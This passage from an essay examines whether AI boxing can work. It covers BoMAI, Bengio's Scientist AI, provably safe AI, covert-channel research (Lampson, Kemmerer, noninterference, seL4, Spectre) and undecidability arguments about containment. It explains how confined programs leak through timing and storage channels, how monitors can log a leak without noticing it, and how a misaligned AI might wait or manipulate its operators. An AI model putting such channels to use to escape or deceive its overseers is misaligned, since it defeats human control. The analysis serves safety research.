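*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) applies a similar idea to an AI that can hold conversations. The AI, called BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the session ends before the door moves, and any remaining rewards are zero. BoMAI is designed to maximize only its reward in the current session. That reward is settled before anything BoMAI has said can affect the outside world, so gaining power there would not increase it.

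In a later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) explain why they remove the AI's incentive to cheat instead of trying to block each way of cheating. An AI that could gain arbitrary power could take control of its own rewards, and no designer can close every loophole that would let it do so.

The sealed room is not quite enough, because the AI has to learn how its rewards work and might learn the wrong thing. It might conclude that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, and consider tricking the operator into starting something that changes that number after he leaves. Cohen and colleagues address this by making the AI favour explanations that need little memory to predict what happens during a session. Each extra unit of memory multiplies an explanation's initial weight by a fixed factor below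 1. If the factor is a half, an explanation that needs ten more units starts with about a thousandth of the weight. An explanation in which outside events affect the current reward has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room, so it should need more memory and start with less weight.

From this they prove that, with a severe enough penalty, the AI will probably at some point stop having any reason to influence the outside world, and will still collect at least as much reward as a human mentor would. They offer only informal arguments about the period before then. The proof assumes that the dangerous explanations need more memory. Their evidence is that, among the better programs on a public leaderboard, memory use increased with the size of their environment. Nobody could run BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

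Even a working BoMAI would have limited use. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the AI is rewarded for convincing the operator, so its answers are correct only to the extent that he can recognise correct ones. They do not consider this dangerous, since people can discover a bad answer, learn from it and ask again. For example, a team could ask the AI to give the best argument against its own earlier proposal.

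BoMAI would be a real improvement for Alice. If it gave her a battery recipe, some of the forty steps might still do harm, but only by accident, as CFCs did. The AI would have picked steps that impressed her and would have had no reason to prefer harmful ones. However, an answer designed to win her approval could also leave her confident about something false. The improvement also depends on building an AI that wants nothing except its reward in the session. Developers who train a system and then discover that it has other goals cannot get the same protection by locking it in the same room.

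The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would remove an AI's goals altogether. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world without acting in it. Given observations and a question, it forms theories that might explain the observations and returns the probability of each possible answer. In principle the evidence determines those probabilities, so the system does not choose its answer. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to build such a system.

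He and his colleagues also suggest using it as a guard that would estimate how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm. The developers would block the action if the probability was too high. Unlike a proof checker, this guard would test directly for harm. But it could warn only of the kinds of harm its theories covered. The developers would also need good evidence that training had produced a system with no goals, rather than one that gave disinterested answers only during testing.

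### Proving a system safe before release

A more ambitious proposal is to prove that an AI's effects will be acceptable. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made such a proposal in 2023. Both also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which describes a family of these proposals. The developers supply a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world and a precise statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI will satisfy the statement if the model is right. If a full proof isn't feasible, the verifier might instead give an upper limit on the probability of harm.

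Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

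If this worked, developers could safely use much richer outputs than theorems, perhaps even battery recipes. But the proof would apply only to a model of the world, which Dalrymple and colleagues require to include every future effect that matters for safety. Engineers can come close to this for a device with a narrow job. For an AI that designs medicines, the model would have to cover human bodies and what people do with the medicines. If it left out some way of causing harm, the AI could be dangerous even with a flawless proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for more effects than are likely to occur, where feasible. This makes the guarantee safer, but if the model allowed for nearly anything, no one could prove that a useful system is safe.

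The precise statement is also hard to write. To require that an AI never harm anyone, developers need formal definitions of harm and of causing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues say that neither is easy to define in general, although proposals exist. They suggest using several statements at once, so that less depends on getting any one right.

Christiano's first post relied on a similar proof. He imagined that the boxed AI would hand over a new AI with evidence of the new AI's friendliness, and that an automatic test would confirm it. One reader objected that such proofs are meant to preserve the good intentions of trusted programmers while an AI modifies itself, and that certifying a finished AI made by a hostile superintelligence would take much stronger methods. Another reader replied that a superintelligence could find the proof itself, and that the hard part would be describing friendliness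 in a formal language. Both comments suggest that the main obstacle is not writing and checking proofs, which AI now does well in mathematics.

### Correct answers that do harm

A proof checker confirms that a statement is true, not that it is safe for people to know. A working method of breaking a code would pass any test of correctness. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods when they announced weaknesses in internet cryptography in December 2026.

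Even in pure mathematics, a true result can have wide effects. In October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a certain logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that many proofs that other problems are hard assumed this hypothesis or a stronger version of it, and have now lost that support. The refutation came with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Checking the proof confirmed that the refutation was correct, but could not have shown whether anyone would be worse off for knowing it.

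Picking a correct solution at random, instead of letting the AI choose one, does not solve this either. Christiano warned that a typical correct solution might itself be dangerous. In his example, perhaps almost all cures for cancer would also wipe out humanity. Picking a cure at random helps much only if deadly cures are rare.

How far checkable proofs avoid the problem depends largely on who chooses the questions. When mathematicians pick a conjecture they have studied for decades, they have a fair idea of what would follow if it were true. If they let the AI suggest what to prove, it can choose which true statements to prove, and a proof checker doesn't limit that choice.

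### Whether safe outputs are useful enough

Yudkowsky thinks that developers would not save anyone by asking an AI only questions with safe answers. A sponge is perfectly safe too, he points out, but building one does not stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. In items 5 to 7 of his list, he argues that a safe AI must also do something about the unsafe ones that other people will build. He calls this a pivotal use, and his example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. He does not recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how much power a pivotal use would require.

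He concludes that "There are no pivotal weak uses" of AI, meaning tasks too modest to be dangerous that would still stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. At the end of item 30, he adds that no AGI output could save the world and also be checked by people before it is used. The proofs of 2026 are valuable to mathematicians, but they fail this standard because they don't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

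Checked proofs could make software harder to attack, settle questions in the theory of AI, and help with the guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues want. No single proof has to be pivotal, because many modest benefits together might make a safe AI much easier to build or an unsafe one much harder to misuse. In 2010, Christiano strongly suspected that verified answers would make it "astronomically easier" to build a friendly AI, and he expected that people would need to box an AI only for a short time. He also said that he did not think boxing was a good idea, and that he studied it because people might not be able to build a friendly AI soon enough.

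Yudkowsky would have to show that no collection of modest results could be enough. His main evidence is that people have looked for a weak pivotal use and found none. This is some evidence, but they were looking for one decisive act and could have missed benefits that accumulate slowly. He also argues that companies and governments cannot simply agree to stop, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so their restraint would only delay the danger. If governments can in fact enforce limits for long enough, modest results will have much more time to add up.

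His opponents would have to name specific outputs and explain how each one makes a dangerous AI less likely. They would also have to show that people can check these outputs for harm as well as correctness, and that the benefits will arrive before somebody builds a misaligned AI without such limits. The mathematics of 2026 supports part of their case by showing that checkable work can go well beyond what people had managed alone. But the developers who produce it have not limited themselves to such work. OpenAI published its Lean proof in October 2026, the month after it began selling agents that send email and make purchases.

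## Why a list of channels cannot be shown to be complete

A proof checker or a list of permitted answers controls only the channel that the developers opened on purpose. The developers must still find and close every other channel. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since 1973, mostly for programs far simpler than an AI, and still cannot confirm that they have found every channel out of a real machine.

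### Lampson's list

In Lampson's problem, a customer runs somebody else's program on confidential data. For example, a firm might pay to use a tax calculator. If the program calculates badly, the firm has the wrong answers as evidence, but a leak to the program's owner usually leaves no sign.

Lampson wrote down the leaks he could think of. The program might keep the data until its owner next ran it, save the data in a file that he could open, or send him a message. It might also encode data in the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. If it can charge any whole number of pence from 1p to £10.24, the 1,024 possible prices let it send ten bits with each bill. Two leaks were subtler. The program can signal through the locks that operating systems use to stop one program from changing a file while another is reading it. It can also signal by varying how hard it works the computer, which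 changes the speed of other programs on the same machine.

Lampson sorted the leaks into three kinds. A storage channel uses anything the operating system keeps that one program can change and another can read, such as a file or a lock. The bill is a legitimate channel, since the program is meant to produce it, and the load on the computer is a covert one. (Usage has shifted since. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, notes that specialists now count storage channels as covert too, along with timing channels, which carry information in how long things take.)

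To confine a program, the operating system has to block every channel, so somebody has to list them all. Lampson expected the list to be surprisingly long but finite. He also wrote that there is "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. He then argued that confinement was possible, but for that argument he assumed that his examples covered every channel. His acknowledgements give a reason to doubt this: both of the subtler leaks, the locks and the load, came from A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, and without him the list might have contained no covert channel.

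Lampson's simplest remedy is total isolation, which forbids the confined program to call any other program. He thought this sufficient but quite impractical, because even an innocent request to the operating system counts as a call. A second remedy, masking, lets the customer decide in advance what goes into each legitimate or covert channel. To mask the bill, the supplier publishes a price formula and the customer works out the charge, though the supplier can still refuse the job. To mask the load, the operating system holds the program to a pace the customer has specified, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless disk activity. Because this may be inefficient, Lampson suggested that some customers might accept a small leak and only limit its rate.

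Masking depends on the list, since a customer can mask only the channels she knows about. Total isolation does not need a list, but it leaves the developers with an AI that can't do anything for them, like the one under concrete.

Two years later, Steven Lipner was more pessimistic about covert channels. According to Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, he thought designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little difficulty, but that closing covert channels might be impossible wherever programs share physical resources. One idea was to give each program a clock that advances only with its own work, so that it could not notice other programs slowing it down. But the computer's users also perceive time, and the operating system cannot control that.

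### A table of shared resources

In 1982 Richard Kemmerer published a more systematic way to search for channels, the shared resource matrix. The analyst draws a table with a row for each resource that programs share and a column for each basic operation. In each cell she marks whether the operation reads the resource, changes it or does both. By convention, "high" means the party with secrets and "low" means the party who must not learn them. In a box for an AI, the AI is high and the outside world is low.

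Here is a small example.

| Shared resource | Save a file | Delete a file | Print a page | Check the printer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free disk space | reads, changes | changes | | |
| Print queue | | | changes | reads |

Saving a file uses disk space and also reveals whether any is left, because the save fails when the disk is full. If high and low can both save files, high can change the amount of free space in a way that low can detect, so the first row contains a storage channel. If high cannot print, the second row is safe. For a timing channel, the analyst also looks for a clock or another time reference that both share, and for a way for high to vary the timing of what low observes. She also has to follow chains in which one resource affects another that low can read.

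The method makes it hard to overlook a combination, because anyone can go through the table cell by cell. Two analysts with the same table should find the same channels. Millen reports that people preferred the method to more formal tools, partly because they could use it with only a summary of the system's commands, though they shouldn't.

However, the method cannot find a channel through a resource that has no row. The table above has no row for the disk's response time, although a busy disk responds more slowly and both parties can notice the delay. Adding that row is easy once somebody has thought of it. The analyst has therefore replaced a list of channels with a list of resources. The new list is shorter and easier to check against the design, but she still has no proof that it is complete.

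### Noninterference

Also in 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition that does not mention particular channels. They called it noninterference. As Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains it, one party does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence what the other sees afterwards. Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* gives the definition as a formula, which for high and low reads

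View_L(*w*) = View_L(P_H(*w*)) for every *w*

where *w* is any sequence of commands from everyone using the system, P_H(*w*) is the same sequence without high's commands, and View_L is what low observes. If the two sides are always equal, low's observations would have been the same had high done nothing. The disk in the table fails this test:

- *w*: high saves a huge file, then low tries to save a small one. Low sees "disk full".
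- P_H(*w*): low tries to save a small file. Low sees "saved".

If the designers give high and low a fixed share of the disk each, low sees "saved" both times.

A program can use a secret without leaking it. Suppose *x* is secret, and a program outputs *y* + *y* if *x* is positive and 2*y* otherwise. The output is 2*y* either way, so *x* does not affect it. If the programmer changes 2*y* to 3*y*, anyone who knows *y* and sees the output can tell whether *x* is positive, unless *y* is 0.

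The formula covers infinitely many sequences, so nobody can test them all. Goguen and Meseguer found conditions on single steps that are enough to prove the formula. The analyst decides which states look alike to low. She then proves that states that look alike give low the same outputs, that applying the same command to two such states leads to states that still look alike, and that high's commands never change how a state looks to low. If all three conditions hold, deleting high's commands from a sequence one at a time never changes what low sees.

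Watching a system run cannot establish noninterference, because a monitor records only what happened, and noninterference also depends on what would have happened if the high side had acted differently. A developer who logs everything a boxed AI does could therefore have a complete record of a leak and find nothing unusual in it.

Full noninterference is also too strict for most useful systems. Even a password checker fails, since its response depends on the secret password. So does any AI that answers questions, because what the reader sees depends on the AI. Rushby therefore studied policies that allow information to flow only by specified routes. In his example, a device sends the body of each message through an encryption unit and sends the address around it unencrypted, because the network has to read the address. The policy allows nothing to pass from one side of the device to the other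 except by these two routes. He adds that what the component on each route must do is a separate problem.

For an AI box, a proof of this kind would show that, within the system the analyst has described, the AI affects the outside only through the output that people check. The developers would still have to deal with that output, but they could stop searching the described system for other channels.

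It took researchers several attempts to get the mathematics of limited routes right. Goguen and Meseguer's first treatment was wrong, as they recognised in their next paper. Haigh and Young gave a better definition, but Rushby argued that their theorem about it was incorrect, and he checked his own theorem by computer.

### Where the proofs stop

A correct proof can miss a channel. Millen learned this at MITRE, an American research organisation, while working on a security kernel, the small part of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. He had just proved that the kernel obeyed the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of rules that stop users from reading files above their clearance and from copying secrets into files that less trusted users can read. The kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, then explained in a meeting how a program with high clearance could signal to one with low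 clearance by using up the disk quota.

His proof contained no mistake. The Bell-LaPadula rules govern who may read or write which objects, and he had not treated the remaining quota as one of those objects. Noninterference does better here because it concerns everything low observes, including error messages. But somebody still has to specify what low observes. According to Purdue University, the definition implicitly assumes that outputs are the only way to get information out. An analyst can include covert channels by counting them as outputs, but this makes the description of the system very complex, and she has to know about a channel before she can include it.

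In the program with the secret *x*, *x* does not interfere if low sees only the number the program outputs. But if low also has a stopwatch, and the processor takes longer to multiply than to add, low can learn whether *x* is positive. The analyst's conclusion about the same program therefore depends on whether she thought of the stopwatch.

Standards for secure computers reflected these limits. According to Proctor and Neumann's *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (1992), the US Defense Department's "Orange Book" required developers seeking its highest rating to use formal methods to try to identify covert channels, but did not require them to find or remove every one. Proctor and Neumann note that formal methods tend to miss timing channels in particular, and that identifying every covert channel is generally infeasible.

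The most thorough proof of this kind concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is a very small core for an operating system. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a version of noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. They assume, much as a defender of boxing would want, that all the ordinary software on the machine is malicious and works together, and that the attacker knows the code and configuration of the whole system. The proof builds on an earlier one, which took about 25 person-years and showed that the code does what its specification requires.

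Attempting the proof also helped to find channels. Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security* records that the proof, completed in March 2013, applies to a version of the kernel with a modified scheduler, the part that decides which program runs next. The original scheduler leaked information through those decisions. Murray and colleagues also identified kernel features that they had to forbid between separated programs, including some whose effects were not immediately obvious.

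The proof does not cover timing. *What the Proofs Assume*, by seL4's developers, explains that the secrecy result assumes their hardware model includes every relevant information channel, and adds, "We know this not to be the case." The theorem is still valid, but it applies only to channels in the model. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described and that several hundred lines of low-level code are correct.

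The developers reasonably object to calling these assumptions a defect, because the proof lets someone who wants to trust the kernel examine a short list of specific assumptions instead of thousands of lines of code. AI can now write formal proofs quickly, as the mathematics of 2026 shows, so developers may soon be able to prove much larger systems secure. This would not help with the last assumption, that the model includes every channel in the physical machine, because whether that is true is not a mathematical question.

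In January 2018, researchers disclosed two families of processor flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, which made the gap between the model of a processor and the real machine a practical problem. To save time, modern processors begin work that may turn out to be unnecessary, and discard the results if it is. But the discarded work still affected how long later operations took, so a program could measure those times and infer data it had no permission to read. Manufacturers had used such shortcuts since the 1990s, in processors that ended up in most of the world's computers, before several teams independently found the flaws within about a year.

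This history shows that a channel can go undiscovered for years, even under close study. Many experts had studied these processors for about twenty years, and the manufacturers had strong reasons to want them secure. A proof about software could not have ruled out the channel either, because the discarded work did not affect the results of any calculation, and a model that describes only results leaves it out.

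People who had studied covert channels thought they were more than theoretical. Millen recalls that for years nobody would say whether a malicious party had ever tried to exploit one, until Bob Morris said at a workshop that one had.

### Removing what programs share

Designers can remove what channels depend on instead of looking for every channel. Proctor and Neumann argued that computers leak because users at different levels of secrecy share processors and memory, and that designers should give each level its own processor. In the extreme version, each level has its own hardware with no connection to the rest. They call such systems inherently free of covert channels, but people have to carry data between the machines by hand, and the procedures may become so complex that mistakes are frequent. Proctor and Neumann also proposed less extreme designs in which the levels share only specially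 built disks and network units. Millen says that nobody built their shared disk server, probably because no sponsor wanted to give up "the comforting cliche that it couldn't be done".

This is good advice for anyone building a box to contain an AI. An AI on its own computer cannot signal through another program's disk space or speed, which removes several rows of the matrix at once. The designer can therefore shorten the list without having thought of every item on it.

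Using separate computers does not show that the remaining list of channels is complete. The computers may still share a building, a power supply and the staff who look after them. Whether any of these can serve as a channel depends on physics and people, and engineers have seen circuits work through physical effects that nobody had planned. Proctor and Neumann can ignore such effects because they define a covert channel as a flaw in a computer system's security policy. The boxing argument has to account for them because it defines a channel as any causal route from inside to outside.

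The defender of an AI box has an easier task than Lampson's customer in another respect, because a covert channel usually needs a receiver. Proctor and Neumann describe pairs of malicious programs, one of which feeds secrets into the channel while the other reconstructs them. A lone AI in a box may have no such partner. If it slows the computer slightly and nothing outside responds, it has achieved nothing. Many of the channels that worry people who protect military secrets would therefore be harmless in this case.

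But someone who is not an accomplice can also respond. An operator who sees the machine slow down might restart it, move the AI to another computer or ask a colleague to investigate. The defender can leave a channel off the list only if she knows that nothing outside will respond to it in a harmful way, and showing this can be as hard as showing that the channel does not exist.

### How nuclear engineers treat missing scenarios

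Nuclear engineers have had to make decisions with incomplete lists for decades. In a probabilistic risk assessment of a power station, analysts list events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe. They then work out what might follow if each safety system works or fails, and estimate how often each sequence would occur. The estimated accident rate is the sum

*R* = *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ

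where *f*₁ is the yearly frequency of the first sequence on the list, and so on. A sequence that nobody listed adds nothing to *R*, so a forgotten accident always makes the plant look safer than it would have looked with that accident included.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2009 guidance, NUREG-1855, uses the term completeness uncertainty for doubt about whether analysts have left something out. It separates this from uncertainty about a number, such as how often a pump fails to start, and uncertainty about how to model something, such as an operator's mistakes under stress. Analysts can often put a rough upper limit on how much a deliberate omission matters, but they cannot do this for a scenario nobody has thought of. For such scenarios the regulator relies on safety margins and defence in depth, which means using several safeguards in series so that if one fails, others remain.

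The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama shows what an assessment can miss. A worker was using a candle to check for air leaks around electrical cables, and the flame ignited the sealing material. The fire disabled several safety systems at once because their cables ran close together. An analyst who treated those systems as independent would have multiplied their small chances of failure and concluded that they would almost never fail together. Fires have since become a standard part of these assessments.

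Engineers can also use operating experience to put an upper limit on the rate of accidents from unlisted scenarios, including ones nobody has thought of. Suppose these scenarios cause accidents at random, at a total rate of *r* per year of operation. The chance of seeing none in *N* years is e^(−*rN*), which is about 5 per cent when *rN* = 3. If a group of similar reactors has run for a total of 1,000 years without such an accident, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that *r* is below 3 in 1,000.

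This reasoning requires accidents to happen by chance and conditions to stay roughly the same. Burst pipes and candle fires happen by chance, but a misaligned AI that understands its situation might wait until it can do more damage. Each new model also makes conditions differ from those in which developers gathered their experience. The nuclear methods are therefore more useful for organising known AI dangers than for limiting unknown ones.

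*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts with a classification of an AI system's features, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and the tools it can reach. Assessors trace pathways from these features to possible harm to society, place each risk in a band of likelihood and severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. They should find more risks this way than by brainstorming, for the same reason that analysts find more leaks with Kemmerer's table than with a list. But, as with his table, an assessor can go through every category and still overlook a danger that fits none of them. The written record at least gives other people specific assumptions to challenge.

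### The undecidability argument

The difficulties so far are practical. Lampson doubted that a rigorous method was likely, and the seL4 developers know that their model omits some channels, but neither proved that a complete list is impossible. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between "impossible" in the sense of a mathematical proof from stated axioms and in the sense of "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky says he has always meant the second. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) tries to prove an impossibility of the first kind.

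The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Suppose somebody has written such a program, *H*. She can then write another program that runs *H* on its own code and does the opposite of the result, running forever if the result is "stops" and stopping if the result is "runs forever". *H* gives the wrong result for this program, so an *H* that is always right cannot exist.

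Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to harm as follows.

1. Suppose somebody has a perfect harm checker, Harm(*R*, *D*). Given any program *R* and any input *D*, it always finishes, and it correctly reports whether running *R* on *D* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if that ever finishes, does something harmful.
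3. Running *T* on *I* harms nobody by itself. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly if *T* halts on *I*.
4. Give HaltHarm to the harm checker. If it reports harm, *T* halts. If it reports no harm, *T* runs forever.
5. The checker can therefore solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*. Since nothing can do this, the perfect harm checker cannot exist.

To extend this result to containing a superintelligent machine, they assume that the machine can run any program that a computer can run, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world, and has at least one harmful action available to it. A guard that contains such a machine would have to stop it whenever it was going to do harm and let it act otherwise. That guard would need the perfect harm checker, so it cannot exist either.

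The proof is correct, and steps 1 to 5 are an instance of a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem is that if a question about what programs do has different answers for different programs, no program can answer it correctly for every program.

### Why the theorem shows less than its title

The theorem concerns a checker that must work for every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that developers only need to understand the particular program they have built. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is also perfectly predictable.

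An undecidable problem can still be solved in particular cases, as an example from Alfonseca and colleagues has since shown. They discuss "busy beavers", very simple abstract machines that run for as many steps as possible for their size before halting. No general method can identify them at every size. When the article appeared, the best known machine with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 other five-state machines were still unresolved, and any of them might have run for longer before halting. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that no five-state machine that halts runs for longer than the known one.

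The definition of containment is also very demanding, because the guard must never stop a harmless action. A guard that may refuse when it is unsure is computable. It could search for a proof that the proposed action is harmless, allow the action if it finds one within an hour, and refuse otherwise. This guard always finishes, and it never allows harm if its definition of harm and its model of the world are right. Given HaltHarm, it would refuse unless it could prove that *T* runs forever. The theorem implies only that this guard will sometimes refuse something harmless.

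Many programmers use a milder version of such a guard every day. The compilers for some programming languages reject any program they cannot verify to be free of certain errors, including some programs that would have run correctly. Programmers accept this and write code that the compiler can verify.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions are possible, and conclude that at best a small rate of error will remain. But a cautious guard's errors can all be refusals of safe plans, so the theorem does not imply that some harm must get through. The more serious concern is that a cautious guard might refuse too much. If it could prove almost nothing about a superintelligent AI's plans, it would block almost everything, and the developers would be back to an AI that is safe but useless. How much it could prove depends on how well people can analyse the systems they build, which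 computability theory does not determine.

CSER suggests making a system easier to analyse by building an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued that such restrictions would be unusable for problems as large as epidemics and climate change. CSER replies that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either. This is right in principle, but developers currently let their AI agents write and run code. CSER also accepts that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

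Yampolskiy deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He reasons that anyone who could control it could also control weaker systems. But a proof that nobody can control it would not show that weaker systems are uncontrollable. He accepts that people can control the simplest ones, since they can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses.

The theorem's most important limit for the question of unknown channels, however, is in step 3. The proof works only if *T* is harmless while it runs, and Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by saying that a Turing machine, the abstract computer in Turing's proof, is isolated from the external world. They therefore assume that computation has no side effects, which is what someone building a box wants to establish. Under that assumption, they prove that nobody can always predict what a program will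 do through the action it is known to have. The theorem doesn't show whether a real computer has other ways of affecting the world.

### AI systems that always stop

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts the theorem for arbitrary AI systems and proposes building systems to which it does not apply. If developers build an AI by connecting a fixed number of parts that each finish in a known time, the whole AI also finishes in a known time. A single pass through an ordinary neural network meets this condition because it consists of a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication.

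In principle, a developer can settle any question about such a system's outputs by trying every input. But there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible messages of just 100 characters, a 241-digit number, so nobody could finish the check. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a property can be decidable and still be impossible to check in practice.

Their more practical suggestion is to filter outputs through a second program, the judge, which examines each output together with the input that led to it. If the judge rejects an output, the system instead sends a harmless substitute that the judge is known to accept. Every output that leaves the system therefore has the judge's approval, whatever the AI was trying to do, and the developers can be sure of this without understanding the AI. The filter works only if the AI always finishes, because the judge can't examine an output that never arrives.

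An AI agent may never stop, because it runs a model repeatedly until it meets some goal, and it may never meet it. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a fixed final state after a certain number of steps. They also consider giving the AI a goal in which the penalty for continuing grows until it outweighs any possible reward, so that stopping eventually becomes the better choice. The counter is safer because it works even if the AI has acquired some other goal.

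An agent that a counter stops after a thousand steps may still do harm on the tenth. The judge would also have to consider how the steps combine. Melo and colleagues say that a guarantee of halting makes the question decidable, but they do not claim to have solved alignment. They say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. For a battery recipe, the judge would have to know what the recipe does to the people who follow it, which Alice could not work out.

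The judge also examines only the output developers send it. A judge could approve every word a boxed AI writes while the AI's calculations change the timing of another program on the same machine, as the discarded work did in the processors of 2018. The guarantee would still hold for the words, but the developers would learn about the change in timing only if somebody thought to measure it.

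## Why a more capable adversary finds routes the defender has not imagined

The processor flaws disclosed in 2018 went unnoticed for about twenty years, although capable people were studying the processors all that time. Step 4 of the argument concerns an AI that is better at this kind of search than they were. To close the routes such an AI would try before it used them, a defender would have to anticipate an opponent more capable than herself.

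### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, told him, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that every writer who imagines a mind smarter than their own runs into this problem.

In 1997, IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict its moves could have played as well as it did by making the moves they predicted. The Arbital article *Vingean uncertainty* explains that IBM's programmers therefore had to give up the ability to foresee the program's moves in order to build one that played better than they did. They could still predict that it would try to win. This inability to predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do is called Vingean unpredictability,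 and someone who faces it can still be confident about the result.

A more capable adversary's unpredictability differs from ordinary randomness, which Arbital shows with an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. Before each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. You are equally unsure what either opponent will do next, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, it is probably a good move for a reason you missed.

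A defender who estimates how often a box will leak by chance is treating the AI inside it like RandomBlue, a hypothetical chess player that picks its moves at random. If the AI is looking for a way out, she should expect the actions she didn't foresee to work against her.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could predict them could make the same decisions, so she would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. The proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance. For example, a beginner can often guess that Deep Blue will take an undefended queen.

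He concludes that AI can never be 100 per cent safe, but this does not follow from the proof alone, because people sometimes know that every action open to a system is harmless without knowing which one it will choose.

### Games on paper and games in the world

Nobody could predict Deep Blue's moves, but anyone who knew the rules of chess could list the legal ones, and none of them could injure Kasparov. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes agents whose possible strategies people cannot list, because no person can hold all of those strategies in mind.

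The classic reason is that the adversary is more intelligent than the defender. But an AI that is less capable than people overall may also find strategies they did not expect, because it may search among possibilities that people find hard to think about. Step 4 could therefore apply to some systems well short of superintelligence.

People can contain even a perfect player when they already know the best reply to every move, as in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Two players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and a child can learn to draw against any opponent, however intelligent.

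In a real room, a tic-tac-toe player who badly wants to win might distract his opponent, alter the paper while she is looking away or bribe the referee. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a program that reaches the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player in the face. Someone could study all 362,880 orders of filling the squares and not discover this strategy, because it isn't part of the game on paper.

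A setting is a rich domain if it has too many possibilities for people to search and too few known limits for them to rule out outcomes. A conversation with a stranger meets both conditions, while chess on paper meets only the first because its rules limit what any move can do.

The designer of a box therefore wants to keep the AI in a small or firmly bounded domain, but she cannot use the narrowness of the domain as evidence that the box is secure. A program that plays noughts and crosses runs on a physical computer, in a building with people in it. Its options are limited to the moves in the game only if she has already closed every other channel, which is what she needs to establish.

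### The air conditioner

If the number of possible routes were the only difficulty, the defender could have the AI submit its plans and reject the dangerous ones. For example, she might never have thought of bribing the referee, but she would recognise it as cheating if she read it in a plan.

Some strategies would get past even a defender who saw them in full. Suppose somebody in the eleventh century wants to cool a house. She might think of running cold river water over nearby surfaces. Arbital supposes that she instead sees a sketch of an air conditioner, which works because a fluid absorbs heat when it evaporates and releases the heat outdoors after a compressor has raised its pressure. She knows nothing of this, or of electric motors, so even a complete and accurate drawing would not look to her like a way to cool anything. An agent is strongly uncontainable if its strategies depend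 in this way on facts the observer lacks.

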